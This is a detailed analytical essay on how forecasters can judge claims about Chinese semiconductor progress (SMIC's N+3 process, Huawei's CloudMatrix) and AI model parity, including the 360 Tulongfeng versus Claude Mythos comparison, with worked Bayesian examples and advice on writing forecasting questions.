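The memory figure is high because memory cells are small, regular and easy to pack. The second figure is misleading. TSMC said N5 was about 1.84 times as dense as its 7nm process, and AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, like many others, multiplied the 7nm density by that number. But TSMC had compared layouts of one Arm processor core, in which designers can trade area for speed, and hadn't used Bohr's formula. SemiAnalysis' *Apple’s A14 Packs 134 Million Transistors/mm²* found that Apple's first N5 chip was only 1.49 times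 as dense as its predecessor.

A rival's claim to match "TSMC 5nm density" could refer to anything from 92 to 177 million transistors per square millimetre, even for logic circuits alone. Density also doesn't measure how fast the transistors switch, how much power they use, the yield (the share of chips that work), what a working chip costs, or how many the factory can make, so a process can match another on density and be worse on all five.

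### SMIC's chips under the microscope

Printing very fine patterns is harder for SMIC than for TSMC because export controls prevent SMIC from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5nm. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use 193nm light, and builds up the finest patterns in several steps, a technique called multi-patterning.

Western analysts have both confirmed and debunked SMIC's advances. TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment* found that SMIC had made a Bitcoin-mining chip with a 7nm process similar in many ways to TSMC's. In 2023, a chip made with the next version of SMIC's process, N+2, appeared in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone.

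The 2025 rumour about Huawei's X90 laptop chip was different, since the chip turned out to be made on the N+2 process again. LaPedus reports in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* that TechInsights also concluded that SMIC probably had no 5nm-equivalent process it could use at scale. That was reasonable, but one laptop is weaker evidence about SMIC's capacity than about the chip inside it, because Huawei could have been saving scarce new chips for its phones. The rumour also influenced forecasts. Hutcheson calculated that Huawei would catch up with the West by 2031 if it kept gaining three months with each node, but the calculation treated 5nm as reached and included a chip that nobody had yet opened.

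The new process arrived six months later. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified it in the Kirin 9030, the processor in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max phone. The report found N+3 meaningfully denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5nm processes. TechInsights makes the density figures available only to subscribers.

SemiAnalysis published many of its own measurements in June 2026, in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). Its team took apart a Kirin 9030 Pro, removed the memory stacked on top of the processor, and used pictures of the bare chip to identify its parts and measure their areas. The team then cut thin slices in two perpendicular directions to view under an electron microscope, because one direction shows the fins (thin ridges of silicon that carry the current) and the other shows the gates that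 cross them. For comparison, the team did the same to the MediaTek Helio G99, a cheap phone chip that TSMC makes with N6, an improved version of its 7nm process.

The slices can be hard to interpret. One cut, meant for the graphics processor, unexpectedly showed rows with three fins for one type of transistor and five for the other. An X-ray analysis of the materials revealed that the cut had landed on memory beside the processor. This memory helped identify how SMIC prints the fins. The fins in the processor cores had been consistent with two methods, but the cores and memory together pointed to one, in which SMIC prints lines 128nm apart and then uses their edges, twice over, to turn each line into four, giving fins 32nm apart.

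The main N5 dimensions below come from Angstronomics, and the rest come from Ahmad and Wagner. They give N+2's gate and metal pitches only indirectly, through the percentage by which each shrank in N+3.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 | TSMC N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63nm | 57nm | 57nm | 51nm |
| Cell height | 252nm | 228nm | 240nm | 210nm |
| Smallest metal pitch | 40nm | 32.5nm | 40nm | 28nm |
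| Density (million per mm²) | not given | 113.4 | 107.7 | 137.6 |

N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than N5, which is consistent with TechInsights' verdict. An analyst who used the inflated figure of 171 million for N5 would calculate a gap of 34 percent, which could make SMIC look nearly twice as far behind.

SMIC has covered a little over half of the distance from N+2 to N5, measured by gate pitch times cell height. This is more progress than some readers inferred from TechInsights. Ahmad and Wagner found that the gate pitch had shrunk by 9.5 percent, whereas Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* took TechInsights' phrase "scaled extension" to mean that the gate and fin pitches had hardly changed.

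I'd

 be more careful about N+3's 5 percent lead over N6. The gate pitches are identical, so the whole lead comes from a 12nm difference in cell height, which the team measured on a few slices of one chip from each factory. On the same N6 chip, it measured wires in one layer 43nm apart where it expected about 40. "As dense as N6" is a safe conclusion, and "denser than N6" is a less safe one.

### The tightest wires

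The equivalence claim in Ahmad and Wagner's title is true but nearly useless. N+3's smallest metal pitch is 32.5nm, compared with 36nm in Panther Lake, the first big product of Intel's far newer 18A process. By that measurement alone, a company without EUV machines has beaten Intel's best process by 10 percent.

Intel doesn't need such tight wires there. Most chips carry both power and signals through wiring on the front, but 18A moves the power lines to the back. This leaves more room for signals, so Intel can space the wires further apart and still fit in more transistors. It could have used 32nm spacing, but Panther Lake relies heavily on fast cells with looser wiring. N+3 is 38 percent less dense overall than 18A's dense library. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call the comparison in their headline cherry-picked.

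SMIC's tight wire spacing is partly a sign of difficulty. To space wires 32.5nm apart without EUV, SMIC has to split each printed line into four, which adds steps, cost and chances for error. TSMC's N6 reaches nearly the same density with wires 40nm apart and simpler patterning.

The finished phone chip is further behind than its density suggests. Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, which is more than five times as much work per watt. Some of that gap is due to Apple's circuit design and TSMC's newer processes, and only running the same design on both companies' processes would show how much is due to SMIC. But Huawei's design improvements, rather than smaller transistors, let the Kirin's middle cores do 17 percent more integer work per clock cycle than those in the previous chip.

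Huawei's forecast of density equivalent to 1.4nm by 2031 depends on a different measure. Because Huawei plans to stack its circuits, it counts all the transistors above each square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner put the target at 295 million. By the same count, they calculate a theoretical 460 million in 2026 for AMD's MI450X, which stacks a 2nm chip on a 3nm one. Huawei could therefore meet its forecast and still have a much lower density than a stacked chip from five years earlier.

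### Who does the measuring

Both firms that took apart the Kirin 9030 sell chip analysis. TechInsights publishes its conclusion for free but charges for the numbers behind it. SemiAnalysis used its report to launch a competing laboratory, advertised custom teardowns throughout, and told readers that TechInsights was up for sale and had underinvested for years. A headline about China beating Intel also attracts more readers than one about China matching TSMC's N6. Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei’s Kirin 9030 to SMIC’s N+3 Process* reports that China put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, two months before the N+3 report, so the firm may have had little Chinese goodwill left to protect.

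None of this makes the measurements wrong. SemiAnalysis would have gained from catching its rival TechInsights in a mistake, but it also found a third-generation 7nm process that falls short of 5nm. Anyone with a suitable microscope can buy the same phone and repeat the work, which outsiders can't do with CAISI's PortBench because its tasks are secret.

### What a teardown can't show

A cross-section of a working chip can't show how many defective ones the factory discarded. The amount of multi-patterning does suggest a high cost, and a phone on sale proves that SMIC can make more than a few samples. Some laboratories also measure speed and power directly. For example, TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* reports electrical tests on individual transistors. But figures for yield, cost and volume have to come from other sources, usually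 rumours from suppliers or a model.

Estimates of SMIC's yields vary widely. LaPedus quotes Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen, whose supply chain contacts put the 7nm yield at 60–70 percent in 2025, up from below 40 percent in late 2023. Sankar thought the yield of SMIC's "5.5nm" process was still below 20 percent and that the process was still in pilot production. Sam Wang, a consultant, calculated yields for three Huawei chips of different sizes and got 25–46 percent at 7nm and 15–36 percent at 5nm. *MIIT Overhypes Lithography Breakthrough* (Cheung, 2024) cites a 2022 article that put the 7nm yield at 15 percent.

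Some of the disagreement is about dates and some is about chip size. If defects land at random, a chip with five times the area will have five times as many on average. A factory where 60 percent of phone chips work would then have a yield of only 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent, for chips five times as large. Real factories tend to do better, because defects cluster and designers of AI chips can switch off a few damaged cores. Still, a yield figure means very little without a chip size. When TSMC announced an 80 percent yield for its early 5nm test chip, AnandTech noted that the yield would be a lot lower for a chip the size of a phone processor.

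For the same reason, success with a phone chip doesn't establish that SMIC can make AI chips on N+3. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields would make the process commercially unviable for AI chips. This is an expert forecast, not something the firm saw under a microscope, but the two are easy to confuse when both appear under the firm's name.

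A teardown gives one of the numbers needed to estimate production volume, the area of the chip. The Kirin 9030 covers about 140 square millimetres, nearly the same as its N+2 predecessor, so roughly 450 fit on a standard 300mm wafer. Sankar estimated that Huawei was buying about 15,000 wafers of 7nm chips a month in 2025. If all of them had been phone processors, Huawei would have had about 4.4 million working chips a month at a 65 percent yield, or about 3.1 million at 46 percent. Every wafer used for AI chips would reduce that. The area can be measured under a microscope to within a few percent, but the yield estimate could be off by a third or more.

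### The machine that couldn't make 8nm chips

China's industry ministry published a list of recommended equipment that included a domestic lithography machine with a resolution of 65nm or better and an overlay accuracy of 8nm or better. In September 2024 many people mistook the overlay figure for the process node, and word spread that China could now make 8nm chips on its own machines.

Overlay is how precisely the machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer below. A machine can align layers to within a distance much smaller than the smallest detail it can print. The size of that detail depends mainly on the machine's resolution, which in this case was 65nm.

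Even as an overlay figure, 8nm is poor. TrendForce (2024) said a 10nm process requires an overlay of 3nm and a 7nm process requires 2nm, along with a resolution of 38nm or better. It doubted the machine could handle even a 40nm process. Cheung found that the Dutch company ASML had sold a machine with slightly better resolution and overlay in 2006.

The exaggeration seems to have come mostly from people reading the list, though Cheung blames the ministry. TrendForce's *Breakthrough in China’s Domestic DUV Equipment to 8nm?* (2024) reported that no Chinese authority or company had confirmed the supposed breakthrough. Lan did call the machine a breakthrough in *Lithography Literacy* (2024), published in the state magazine Beijing Review, but gave its specifications correctly and warned readers against "blind optimism".

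SMIC was already selling 7nm chips when China's best listed machine couldn't make a 28nm chip, because Chinese chipmakers do their advanced work on imported ASML equipment. It would be the opposite mistake to judge SMIC by the limits of Chinese machines. In 2024, the chips China could make with foreign machines were more than a decade ahead of those it could make without them.

### Huawei against Nvidia: the same computing power, four ways

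People who buy AI hardware want computing power and care little about gate pitch. A company with weaker chips can supply that power by connecting more of them. Ren Zhengfei made this argument for Huawei, and American officials relied on a similar comparison of whole systems when they relaxed the export controls.

Enough figures are public to compare Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* puts Huawei's system at 300 petaflops, or 300,000 trillion operations a second, and calls that almost double Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts Nvidia's at about 180 petaflops. According to The Day After AI's *Huawei CloudMatrix 384 vs Nvidia GB200 NVL72*, Huawei's system fills 16 racks, compared with one for Nvidia's.

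| Basis | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei as a share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 167% |
| Per chip | 0.78 petaflops | 2.5 petaflops | 31% |
| Per rack | 19 petaflops | 180 petaflops | 10% |
| Per watt | uses 4.1 times the power | – | 41% |

Huawei is 67 percent ahead or 90 percent behind, and all four lines describe the same two machines.

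Sixty Huawei systems can match the computing power of 100 Nvidia systems, but they contain 23,040 chips instead of 7,200, fill 960 racks instead of 100, and use about two and a half times as much electricity. This may be a good choice in a country with plenty of power and land, and SemiAnalysis argues that the design suits China's strengths. A company with a fixed electricity supply would get less than half as much computing from Huawei's systems as from Nvidia's.

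These are peak speeds from specifications, not measurements of real work. They also apply only to BF16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips* notes that Nvidia's system gets faster in narrower formats such as FP8 and FP4. For a customer whose models can use four-bit numbers, the ratio will probably be worse for Huawei than the table shows. However, Huawei's whole system has 3.6 times as much memory as Nvidia's.

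Huawei has also published results from running a real model, DeepSeek's R1. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* reports that the CloudMatrix produced 1.29 tokens a second for each teraflop (a thousandth of a petaflop) of computing power when writing answers, which Huawei's paper presents as more efficient than Nvidia's software. This measures how well the software uses the chip. A chip with a third of a rival's teraflops must produce three times as many tokens per teraflop to match its speed. One of Huawei's scientists said the company had published the paper to build domestic confidence in Chinese chips.

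### The newer claims

Announcements about the next generation of Chinese chips have the same ambiguities. *昇騰950算力是英偉達同級別6.7倍* (2026), from the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao Daily (星島日報), reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 "supernode" has 6.7 times the computing power of its Nvidia counterpart. If Huawei's system contains more than 6.7 times as many chips, each chip has less computing power than Nvidia's. DIGITIMES's *China's Nvidia H200 challengers look beyond GPU power* (2026) covers a smaller Chinese company, Iluvatar CoreX, which reported beating Nvidia's H200 on selected metrics. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how many metrics the company left out.

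*MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei's Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports a December 2026 claim by MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, that M4 ran at 1,589 tokens a second per chip, the same speed as rival models on Nvidia's GB300. But the comparison changes both the model and the chip. A model that does less arithmetic for each token will run faster on any hardware, so M4 might simply be lighter than its rivals. M4 also moves part of its working memory onto solid-state drives to get around the limits of the chip's own memory, which is MiniMax's engineering and not a property of the Ascend. The result may be enough for a customer who would be happy with M4, but comparing the chips would require running M4 on a GB300 as well, with software tuned equally well for both.

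In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) ran small independent benchmarks of the new Ascend 950PR's computing and memory performance for SemiAnalysis. They consider Huawei's software mature, and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028, or even 2027. Although people would probably cite that as proof that Huawei has caught up, it would be weak evidence, because DeepSeek can't buy all the Nvidia chips it wants and may settle for something worse.

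Huawei is furthest behind in total supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes, and estimate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. They think Huawei will improve substantially by 2030 but is unlikely to catch up, because export controls limit what it most needs in order to expand. If the average Huawei chip has about a third of the computing power of the average Nvidia chip, as in the CloudMatrix comparison, Nvidia must be making about eight times as many chips, so Huawei would still supply only about an eighth as much computing power even if its chips matched Nvidia's.

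## How forecasters should discount an announcement

The best starting point is how earlier claims turned out. This table lists eleven well-known claims from 2024 to 2026, each with a result from someone other than the developer.

| Claim | Independent result | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus beats GPT-4 (March 2024) | First in Arena's votes for a few weeks | Yes, narrowly |
| Reflection 70B is the best open model (September 2024) | No better than an older Llama on MMLU | No |
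| OpenAI's o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath (December 2024) | About 10% for the released model | No |
| DeepSeek R1 is on par with OpenAI's o1 (January 2025) | About level in Arena's votes | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick is near the top of Arena's ranking (April 2025) | Ordinary version ranked 32nd | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview is a leap in hacking (April 2026) | Well ahead on one CAISI test, slightly behind GPT-5.5 on another | Mostly |
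| DeepSeek V4 Pro trails by 3–6 months (April 2026) | About 8 months, by CAISI's estimate | Nearly |
| GLM-5.2 is between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding (June 2026) | 12 and 19 points below Opus 4.8 on CAISI's software tests | No |
| Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | Well behind the best American models at hacking | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (September 2026) | 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features, 62.7% without | Yes, in that harness |
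| Kimi K3.1 Pro matches or approaches the best closed models (October 2026) | Above GPT-6 Astra on one index, about four months behind at hacking | Mostly |

Six of the eleven claims held up fully or mostly, one came close and four failed. The sample is small and far from random. People remember these cases because someone tested the claim and the result made news, so untested claims are missing. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. The table includes no chips, partly because the best-known false report, that SMIC had reached 5nm by May 2025, was a rumour and not an announcement.

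In three of the four failures (o3, Llama 4 and Reflection 70B), the system people could use wasn't the one that got the impressive score.

Matt Shumer, who ran a small AI writing company, announced Reflection 70B as the world's top open-source model, made by training one of Meta's Llama models to notice and correct its own mistakes. Within days, Artificial Analysis tested the published weights and found that they scored the same on MMLU as Llama 3-70B, and lower than the newer Llama that Reflection was supposed to improve on. Shumer blamed a faulty upload and let testers use a privately hosted version. That version did better, but users found signs that it was passing their questions to Anthropic's Claude. Shumer's partner in the project denied this, and later admitted that a bug in the test code had inflated some of the original scores.

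### Late software and what investors made of it

Long before language models, software companies were announcing products that didn't exist yet, which the trade called vaporware. Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) studied 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995, and found that 47 percent came out more than three months late. Hendricks and Singhal (1997) found that when 101 firms admitted to such delays, their market value fell by 5.25 percent on average, so investors must have believed at least some of what the firms had promised.

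*Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals* (Prasad Mishra and Bhabra, 2001) found that share prices rose after announcements that contained evidence and were hard to reverse, but didn't react to announcements that a company could easily take back. A statement about an unreleased model is easy to retract, while publishing a model's weights is about as hard to reverse as an AI announcement can be, because anyone can then test the model for as long as they like.

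Ignoring the second kind completely may go slightly too far. *Vaporware* (Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm, 2010) models a firm that announces products in advance and has a reputation to protect. Although the firm's announcements are cheap talk, they can convey some information about a product's quality.

The delays matter most for promises with a date, such as Huawei's chips for 2031. If nearly half of ordinary software was late, a forecaster shouldn't expect a new way of stacking circuits to arrive on time.

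### From a claim to a probability

Forecasters can use Bayes' rule to calculate the discount. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new models match the leader, and developers announce a match for 95 percent of those 100 and for 50 percent of the other 900. That makes 95 true announcements and 450 false ones, so the probability that an announced match is real is 95 out of 545, or about 17 percent.

Now an independent tester gives all 545 models a held-out test that 80 percent of true equals and 10 percent of the others pass. The models that pass are 76 true equals and 45 others, so a model that passes has a 63 percent chance of being a true equal. That is a rise of 46 points, compared with 7 from the announcement. A model that fails has about a 4 percent chance.

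The 10 percent is only an illustration. A forecaster can get a rough figure for a real developer by counting how many of its last ten or twenty releases matched the best model at the time. If 30 percent did, the same announcement raises the probability of a match from 30 to 45 percent, and the same test then raises it to 87 percent.

The 55 percent success rate in the table of eleven claims already reflects the effect of an announcement, because every case in the table is one. Starting from that rate and raising it because of the announcement would count the announcement twice. The rate is also higher than 17 percent because the table mostly covers leading developers and includes two that admitted they were behind.

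The result depends heavily on how often the claimant would say the same thing if it were false:

| Chance of making the claim if it is false | Probability after the announcement | After a held-out test as well |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 17% | 63% |
| 20% | 35% | 81% |
| 5% | 68% | 94% |

When a company that is about to sell shares calls its model "frontier-level", forecasters should give the announcement no weight and wait for the test. They should discount a claim much less if the developer publishes the weights, names the reference system and gives a score that anyone can check. Moonshot admitted in July 2026 that K3 trailed two American models, so its stronger claim for K3.1 Pro in October deserved a smaller discount than the same claim would have from Z.ai, whose claim for GLM-5.2 had just failed on CAISI's software tests.

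Ten news reports of one announcement count as one piece of evidence. In the example, the announcement multiplies the odds by 95/50, or 1.9. A forecaster who multiplied by 1.9 for each of the ten reports would go from 10 percent to almost 99 percent, even though the last nine added no information. A report counts separately only if the reporter found something new, for example by asking an outside expert who had used the system.

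A second held-out test is weaker evidence if it covers nearly the same skills as the first, because most models that passed the first by luck or narrow training will also pass the second. Suppose that, of the models that passed the first test, 95 percent of those that truly match the leading model pass the second, as do 60 percent of the rest. Passing the second test then raises the probability that a model matches the leading one from 63 to 73 percent. Treating the two tests as independent would raise it to 93 percent.

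### Adding months to a stated lag

When a developer states or implies how far its model lags the frontier, a forecaster can adjust that figure instead of asking whether the claim is true. DeepSeek put V4 Pro 3 to 6 months behind the frontier, while CAISI put it 8 months behind, 3.5 months more than the midpoint of DeepSeek's range. Z.ai's claim for GLM-5.2 implied a lag of at most 2 months, and CAISI measured about 6. Moonshot's claim for K3.1 Pro implied little or no lag, and UK AISI found about 4 months. Based on these three cases, a forecaster would add roughly four months to the lag a developer states or implies.

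The three agree mostly by luck. Z.ai's claim was about coding, CAISI's figure was about overall ability, and UK AISI tested only hacking. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2's lag was 3.4 months and K3.1 Pro scored above GPT-6 Astra, so the corrections would have been about 1.4 months for GLM-5.2 and zero for K3.1 Pro. A forecaster using this method has to take the correction from the same scale that will later decide the forecast, and any one scale has very few cases.

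With so little data, it makes sense to consider the usual lag as well. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, observes that every four to six months a new open-weight model prompts claims that open models have never been closer to the leading ones, while the gap stays at about six months. This is more believable because Lambert builds open models and calls himself one of their biggest advocates. If a developer claims to have no lag, the correction gives four months and the usual lag is six, so five is a reasonable estimate. But Lambert wrote in February, and K3.1 Pro may be a sign that six months is now too long.

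### A Chinese answer to Mythos

In June 2026 Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, told a conference in Beijing that its new tool Tulongfeng, which searches software for security flaws, was "China's version of Mythos". Outsiders had no way to test this claim. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Zhou claiming "Mythos-equivalent capabilities". 360 said the tool had found 3,432 flaws and that Chinese authorities had confirmed 105 of them. Reuters couldn't verify either number.

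Zhou also admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30 percent behind in basic ability. The two statements are compatible because Tulongfeng is a team of AI agents with access to 360's tools and databases of known flaws. Zhou argued that a good team can make up for a weaker model. Huawei similarly argues that connecting more chips can make up for weaker ones.

The claim named a reference system and a skill, finding flaws, but gave no margin and no test. Readers can't judge a count of 3,432 flaws without knowing how serious they were, how much human help the tool had and how long it ran. Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview had found "thousands" of major flaws had the same weakness. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* mentions critics who could find only a few dozen public entries crediting Anthropic. But Mozilla said Mythos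 had helped it find more than 270 flaws in its Firefox browser. As of June, no organization of similar standing outside China had said anything like that about Tulongfeng.

360 had plenty to gain because it sells security to companies and government bodies that couldn't buy Mythos. Zhou, who sits on China's top political advisory body, described such tools as a national strategic asset. CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a Chinese trade report, says selected Chinese companies would get access first.

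The claim became stronger as it spread. CBINEWS reports that Zhou called Tulongfeng equal to Mythos and ahead of it in some respects, but its headline says that Tulongfeng surpasses Mythos. The Wall Street Journal ran a headline saying that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, but the story said so only for "some cybersecurity scenarios" and relied mainly on GLM-5.2. Other coverage added little. Quartz (2026) credited Reuters for the details, TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* repeated the same numbers, and ChinaTechNews (2026) reposted the start of TechRadar's article. For a forecaster, these reports count as one source because they all trace back to the same speech. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Chinese Cyber Firm Claims New AI Tool Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos*, did note that it wasn't clear whether anyone overseas could use or check the tool.

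The most useful criticism was two months old by then. In April, 360 had said that its own AI system had found close to 1,000 flaws. Insurance Journal (2026) reported on a study of those claims by Eugenio Benincasa, who researches Chinese hacking at ETH Zurich. Benincasa thought the system looked significant but short of the reasoning described for Mythos, and considered it closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of the work but doesn't do all of it alone. SecurityWeek adds that 360 had claimed a Windows flaw that Microsoft credits to researchers from Taiwan and South Korea.

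Anthropic's chief executive had suggested that Chinese developers might reach the level of Mythos in 6 to 12 months. Zhou's claim came after about two months. In CAISI's tests that summer, GLM-5.2 scored less than half of what Mythos Preview did on ExploitBench, so 360's agents would have had to close a large gap in performance if they ran on a model of that quality.

### What came out later

By late October, Tulongfeng had a score that outsiders could compare with Mythos's. *CyberGym* tests AI agents on 1,507 real flaws in 188 software projects. The agent gets the code and a description of a flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. When the benchmark was new, the best agents managed about 20 percent. LLM Stats' *CyberGym* lists Mythos Preview at 83.1 percent. Tulongfeng averaged 99.4 percent over three runs, according to the Chinese financial site 中金在线's *刷新世界记录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym*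 (2026), which reads like company publicity.

This win is less decisive than it looks because others have also beaten Mythos Preview. Tencent (2026) reports 84.0 percent for its agent running on Z.ai's GLM-5.1, and CGAIG's *Fudan Team Ranks Second Globally in Latest International AI Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2026) reports 91.2 percent for an agent from Fudan University. The security company NSFOCUS reports 95.0 percent with GLM-5.3.

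| System | CyberGym score |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 68.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% |
| Tencent's agent, with GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
| Fudan University's agent | 91.2% |
| NSFOCUS's agent, with GLM-5.3 | 95.0% |
| 360's Tulongfeng | 99.4% |

It is much more likely that CyberGym doesn't measure what was special about Mythos Preview than that four Chinese teams had overtaken it by October. GLM-5.1 gained 15 points just from moving to Tencent's harness, enough to pass Mythos Preview, though nobody considers the two models equal. Every software flaw in the benchmark is also already known, whereas Anthropic's main claim was that Mythos can find and exploit flaws nobody knew about, a point *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes about hacking benchmarks in general. The headline in 中金在线 blurs this difference by calling the score a success rate for discovering flaws, while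 the article itself calls it a rate for reproducing them.

An agent with web access might also look up a known flaw. Tencent's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026) says the company blocked most of the internet for its next run to prevent this, and its agent solved 1,278 of the 1,507 tasks, or 85 percent. Tencent had also switched to the newer GLM-5.2, so the result doesn't show how much web access matters. 中金在线 doesn't say whether 360 restricted its agent's web access.

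Tulongfeng also became the first product to pass an assessment by CAICT, a Chinese government research institute. *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026), in the Chinese telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报, describes twelve requirements, including the variety of software the tool can examine and the accuracy of its findings. The assessment is better evidence than a speech because an outside institute checked the product, but passing doesn't show whether Mythos would have done better.

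By September, the count of flaws had risen to more than 10,000, according to a company notice, 财经网's *再获“黑客奥斯卡”大奖* (2026). A national database and similar bodies had confirmed 260 of them, or about 2.6 percent, down from 3.1 percent in June. The claimed total had therefore grown faster than the confirmed number. The low share doesn't prove that the other flaws are worthless, since the authorities may be slow or 360 may submit only its most serious finds. By the end of October the total was over 15,000, and 360 said more than 500 companies were using the tool.

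Suppose a forecaster had given the June claim a 10 percent chance of being true before 360 made it. If there was an 80 percent chance that 360 would make the claim even if it were false, the speech raises the forecast to 12 percent. If 95 percent of tools as good as Mythos could match Tulongfeng's CyberGym score, and 70 percent of somewhat weaker tools could too, the score raises the forecast to 15 percent. The CAICT result and the 500 customers might justify raising it to 20 percent.

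Tulongfeng is more likely to match Mythos Preview now, in December, than it was in June. UK AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that 360 could download, performs about as well as Claude Mythos 5 at breaking into simulated networks. Breaking into networks isn't the same skill as finding unknown flaws, but the result makes a Chinese equal of Mythos Preview far more plausible. If one appears, people will probably say that Zhou was right, although his claim was about a tool that existed in June.

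### Which checks to do first

Most forecasters can't run a laboratory, so they should start with the cheapest checks. The costs here are rough guesses for checking a released language model.

| Check | Cost | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the claim's blanks | Minutes | David Sacks calling GLM-5.2 "on par", without naming the American models |
| Look for missing tests | An hour | GPT-4o's launch, with six of Anthropic's ten benchmarks |
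| Get access to the released system | Minutes, or never | Reflection 70B and Llama 4 |
| Reproduce one published score | A day or two | o3 on FrontierMath |
| Run a held-out test | Weeks | GLM-5.2 on PortBench |
| Watch real use | Months | Google's PaLM |

Many claims fail the check in the first row because they are too vague about which version, which skill and how close the match is. With Tulongfeng, an outsider could do the first two checks on the day of the speech but could not complete the third. Refusing access is a bad sign if the developer has no other reason to refuse. 360 and Anthropic both had such a reason, since a tool that finds flaws also helps attackers.

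Trying to reproduce a published score is more useful for catching a false claim than for confirming a true one, because most published scores are accurate. Suppose the score can be reproduced for 95 percent of systems that match the leader and 85 percent of those that don't. If a forecaster starts with a 17 percent chance that a system matches the leader, reproducing its score raises that chance to only 19 percent, while failing to reproduce it lowers the chance to 6 percent.

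As an easy substitute for a held-out test, Chan suggests keeping a private set of problems from one's own work that current models can't solve, and trying them on each new release. Twenty such problems won't establish that two models are within 5 points of each other, but they can quickly show that one is far behind.

Evidence from real use is slow to appear but hard to fake. In October 2026, Microsoft's list of people who had reported flaws in its products included the entry "Yuki Chen using GLM from z.ai". Microsoft credits people only after confirming that the flaw exists, and it has no reason to promote a Chinese model. However, *顶级白帽跳槽智谱，用AI挖微软漏洞，微软还得说谢谢* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that Chen had been Microsoft's researcher of the year five times and used to run 360's institute for finding flaws. Chen had found many Windows flaws without GLM, so the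 entry shows that the model was useful to an expert, but not that it could have done the work alone.

A forecaster can stop checking a claim when no remaining check would change the decision. A company that is only deciding whether to try a model for routine programming can skip all the checks and try it.

### Questions that a press release can't settle

A forecasting question needs the same details as a good claim, plus a judge. FrontierMath shows what can go wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey that asked people to predict the best scores on several benchmarks by the end of 2025. It gives the starting point for FrontierMath as 2 percent, or "24% after o3", a jump that relied on OpenAI's own score.

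Suppose the question had been "Will an AI system score 20 percent on FrontierMath in 2025?" Many people would have considered it settled before the year began, but the o3 that OpenAI later released scored well below 20 percent. The answer still turned out to be yes, because the best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7 percent. A better question would be "Will Epoch AI publish, by 31 December 2025, a score of at least 20 percent from its own test of a publicly available model?"

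The survey also shows why a forecasting question needs a set date for checking the result. Epoch AI first listed 66.3 percent as the best 2025 result on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, and later changed it to 72.6 percent. The answer to whether the best result was above 70 percent would have been no before the change and yes after it.

For Tulongfeng, a workable question might be:

> By 31 December 2027, will a tester independent of both companies report that Tulongfeng found at least 90 percent as many serious new flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, in the same software and on the same budget? Only flaws that the software's maintainers confirm count. If nobody publishes such a comparison, the question is void.

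The last sentence matters most because without it, the question would mainly be about whether anyone will run the test. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the tools are equal, a 30 percent chance that someone compares them, and an 80 percent chance that a tool that is equal would pass. Ignoring lucky passes, the chance of a "yes" is then about 14 percent. A reader who saw that number would think forecasters doubted that Tulongfeng matched Mythos Preview, even though they gave it a 60 percent chance.

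Forecasters learn nothing from a question that is voided, and this one has a good chance of being voided because few people can use either tool. It may be better to ask a less exact question that is sure to get an answer, such as how many flaws Microsoft will credit 360 with finding next year.

### When doubt costs more than belief
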